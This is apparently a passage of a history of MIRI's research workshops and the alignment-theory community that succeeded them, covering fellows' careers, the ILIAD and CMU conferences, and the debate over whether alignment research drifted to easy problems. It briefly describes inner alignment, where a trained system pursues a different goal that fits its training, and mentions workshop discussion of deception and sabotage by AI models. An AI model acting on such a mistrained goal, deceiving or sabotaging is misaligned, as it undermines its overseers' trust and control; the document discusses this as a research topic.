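MIRI held three weekend workshops in 2017 and one in 2018. The first, in March 2017, was for technically trained people who had not worked much with MIRI. One of its eleven participants, Alex Appel of the University of Nevada, took part in the 2018 workshop as a MIRI intern.

The next workshop, the fourth on machine learning, was in April. MIRI lists the same ten participants for it as for the November workshop. This is almost certainly a copying error, so we don't know who came. If the list were right, Sam Eisenstat, for instance, would have worked at Google in late March and at MIRI a week later.

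The November workshop was about how agent foundations related to the research Christiano was now doing at OpenAI. The last workshop, on 20–22 July 2018, brought together 13 people, most of them interns from MIRI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, to discuss the foundations and open problems of the whole field. They had a weekend to cover a much broader subject than the one theorem four people had spent a week trying to prove six years earlier.

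In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, because it worried that some might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Some of its theory still appeared, including the paper on Cartesian frames. But the policy conflicted with the earlier plan of attracting outsiders through open problems and a public forum, since newcomers couldn't join in research that MIRI wouldn't discuss.

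By January 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its main priorities and was calling for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It closed the MIRIx programme the same year.

MIRI still uses short programmes to find staff, but the subject is now governance. *Announcing: 2026 MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* offered 5 to 20 people $1,200 a week for eight weeks of research. As with the 2013 workshops, one of the main goals was to find people to hire full-time.

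### The summer fellows

The closest successor to the workshops was MIRI's summer fellows programme, where Garrabrant had defined inductive coherence in 2015. On 10 July 2018, all the attendees had a whole day to write up their ideas for the AI Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 resulting posts, by 24 people. Many more people took part than in the December 2013 workshop, and they had much less time.

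The posts ranged from decision theory to making neural networks easier to understand. Demski and Garrabrant, who were already on MIRI's staff, wrote the two that drew the most comments, while two others drew none. A day is probably too short to find out whether an idea is new.

The posts from that day matter less than the people who wrote them. Three of those people, Evan Hubinger, Joar Skalse and Vladimir Mikulik, published an influential paper in 2019 with Garrabrant and Chris van Merwijk on what researchers now call inner alignment. The problem is that a system trained to do one thing may acquire a different goal that happens to fit its training. For example, if the exit of every training maze is green, a program may learn to look for green things instead of exits. This problem applies to neural networks as people build them, so machine learning researchers could take it up much more easily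 than the Löbian obstacle.

Two other fellows, Daniel Herrmann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later helped to run conferences on alignment theory.

The programme held another writing day on 22 August 2019. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists more than 30 posts from it. The best received was Daniel Kokotajlo's, on the danger that agents might rush to make binding threats before their rivals can. John Wentworth, who later became one of the best-known advocates of theoretical work on alignment, wrote four posts, including one on logical induction.

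### Where ten participants went

The table follows ten people from their first appearance at one of MIRI's workshops or the colloquium.

| Person | First event | Affiliation then | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2012 | UC Berkeley | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | UC Berkeley | MIRI, then UC Berkeley |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | MIRI |
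| Jacob Hilton | November 2013 | Oxford | OpenAI, then ARC |
| Jan Leike | November 2013 | Freiburg | DeepMind, OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | Twitter | Google, then MIRI |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | UCLA | MIRI |
| Vanessa Kosoy | May 2015 | Metaqube | CORAL |
| Victoria Krakovna | June 2015 | Harvard | DeepMind |
| Tom Everitt | Colloquium, 2016 | Australian National University | DeepMind |

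All ten went on to work on alignment, and half worked for a leading AI company at some point. But their careers are easy to follow because they stayed in the field. Most of the outsiders who attended the 2015 introductory workshops never appear on MIRI's lists again.

MIRI's influence on the ten also varied widely. It hired four of them, but Leike had spent only ten days at its workshops before the colloquium and might well have gone into AI safety anyway.

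Not everyone who joined a company gave up theory. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment team before he went to ARC, a nonprofit, to work on "heuristic arguments". These use reasoning short of proof to estimate what a neural network will do, so they are related to the workshops' old problem of logical uncertainty. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* objects that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and "dumb hacks", and that alignment progress probably will too. Open Philanthropy's advisers had similar doubts about MIRI.

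### Conferences without MIRI

In June 2024, *Announcing ILIAD* invited applications to a conference on the mathematics of alignment, to be held in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September. Tickets were free, help with travel costs was available, and participants could propose and lead sessions. Many more people applied than there were places. About 120 attended, roughly nine times as many as at MIRI's largest research workshop of 2013.

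Several speakers and session leaders at ILIAD had connections to MIRI. Garrabrant and Kosoy were among the speakers, Herrmann led the sessions on agent foundations, and Everitt led those on how an AI's design gives it incentives. But agent foundations was only one of five tracks. Two others covered singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn, and computational mechanics, which studies how natural processes store and use information. Both theories came from academics outside MIRI's circle. ILIAD is therefore partly a continuation of MIRI's community and partly a new community with better links to physics and statistics.

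The conference has become annual. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) listed Garrabrant and Hilton among the people expected to attend in August 2025, and a copy of the conference's website on Longterm Wiki confirms that the event took place. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026) described a conference planned for 150 to 200 people in August 2026.

A smaller series at Carnegie Mellon University is closer to MIRI's old workshops. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* advertised a five-day conference in March for 30 to 40 people. The suggested topics included logical inductors, logical counterfactuals and updateless decision theory, all of which MIRI's workshops had covered a decade earlier. The organisers welcomed papers but couldn't pay for travel. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (2025) describes the next conference, for about 35 people, as the third in the series. Everyone had to apply,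 including local students.

A group of people interested in MIRI's problems has survived without MIRI, and it is large enough to hold a week-long event. It is still small compared with the rest of the field. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), more than 300 researchers attended that workshop, where much of the discussion was about deception and sabotage by existing AI models.

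Nobody has measured what the conferences achieve. By late 2025, one of Gietelink Oldenziel's donors had become more sceptical of conferences in general and wondered whether people went mainly to feel important. The donor worried less about agent foundations conferences. That distinction seems plausible, because few theorists have colleagues at their workplace who work on the same problem.

### Did the field choose easier problems?

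After the first ILIAD conference, Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field had drifted to easy problems. He compared the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Wentworth thought this could happen even if every researcher was honest. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, even when someone could have tampered with the sensors used to check its answers. After a few months she understands why this is hard but has no results, and she moves to another subject. Bob works on having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. He gets small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not his problem is the important one.

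He also thought that newcomers tended to avoid a problem if they couldn't see where to start. His remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because they could borrow methods from many areas. He wanted them to form a mostly separate community, and saw ILIAD as its beginning.

Leo Gao answered that work on today's models might turn out to be the path to a solution, and he drew an analogy with earlier work on neural networks. Specialists in language had long insisted that these networks learned only the surface of language and so were no progress towards real understanding, but that work led to GPT-2, GPT-3 and much more capable systems. Wentworth replied that most research is bad in any field, and that he objected to the bad research in alignment attracting the most attention. Gao responded that GPT-2 had been unpopular with many academics when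 it came out, so attention was a poor guide in that field too.

They agreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Wentworth thought it might plausibly solve the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seemed to have.

Another commenter objected that theory itself gives researchers few signs of whether they are getting closer to anything useful. A proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe anything we will build. Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob therefore also applies to agent foundations, and Steinhardt's old complaint about easy theorems on modal agents describes a similar tendency to choose problems because they are easy. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk in which Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind similarly argued that many theoretical proposals were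 still disconnected from empirical research, and discussed how theorists could make them more useful to people who train AI systems.

In the comments under *The Field of AI Alignment*, Kosoy, whom MIRI had supported in the past, said that Wentworth had left out MIRI's own history. She argued that because MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, many people concluded that every similar approach was hopeless when it more or less admitted defeat. She considered its contributions solid but thought that it had become an echo chamber, was badly organised, and had ignored earlier research out of hubris. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found examples of neglected research, such as the literature on delayed answers. If Kosoy is right, MIRI's close association with the subject helped to start it but later held it back.

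Her account and Wentworth's are compatible but lead to different advice, because a mostly separate community of theorists could easily become another echo chamber. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, was uncomfortable with Wentworth's praise for it. In his parody of Wentworth's post, a physicist called John finds it easier to dismiss other researchers than to read them. He worried that such dismissals would make it harder to win support for theory.

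Later reviewers of Wentworth's post were still divided. One pointed out that the field was growing every year, including many approaches to agent foundations, and thought that what Wentworth called streetlighting was often a sensible choice of solvable problems. Another found the description of streetlighting insightful but doubted that researchers always had to confront the central problem directly, since people with good judgement could also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

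### Reviewers, students and time

The new community still has MIRI's old difficulty with publication. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) notes that alignment had nothing like an academic journal. ILIAD's organisers decided to publish papers from the conference because fields such as game theory had benefited from a conference followed by a journal. Nine papers from 2024 took more than eight months to appear, a delay the organisers called "silly". They had assigned reviews at random among the people who submitted papers, so reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise.

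For the second issue, they planned to finish reviews within two months and pay about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an exceptional one. They would post submissions publicly during review, and anyone could comment. One reviewer of each accepted paper would get another $100 to write a second abstract saying what the reviewer would have liked to know before starting. MIRI's early papers had no review process like this.

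A separate journal for the whole field is now in preparation. *An Alignment Journal* argues for it by criticising both methods MIRI relied on. Workshops are expensive to attend, filter papers poorly and don't provide publications that help a career. Forums are very fast, but experts usually give careful attention only to the most popular posts. The second criticism seems slightly unfair to MIRI's forum, where Eisenstat refuted two little-known conjectures. It is fairer to the large general forums that replaced it, where technical posts compete for attention with everything else.

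Iliad, the organisation behind the conferences, also trains students. MIRI mostly left training to a reading list, and few people would prepare alone with textbooks, as Soares did. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) describes a full-time, month-long course that runs every second month. It is for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and comes with lecture notes, coding problems, and exercises with solutions.

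In August 2026 Iliad announced three more groups of research fellows. Gietelink Oldenziel and his colleagues wanted to bring people into the field as soon as possible because they expected very powerful AI soon. The following month he wrote that superintelligence by Christmas was plausible if companies kept racing. By comparison, logical induction took about three years from Garrabrant's first idea to the finished paper.
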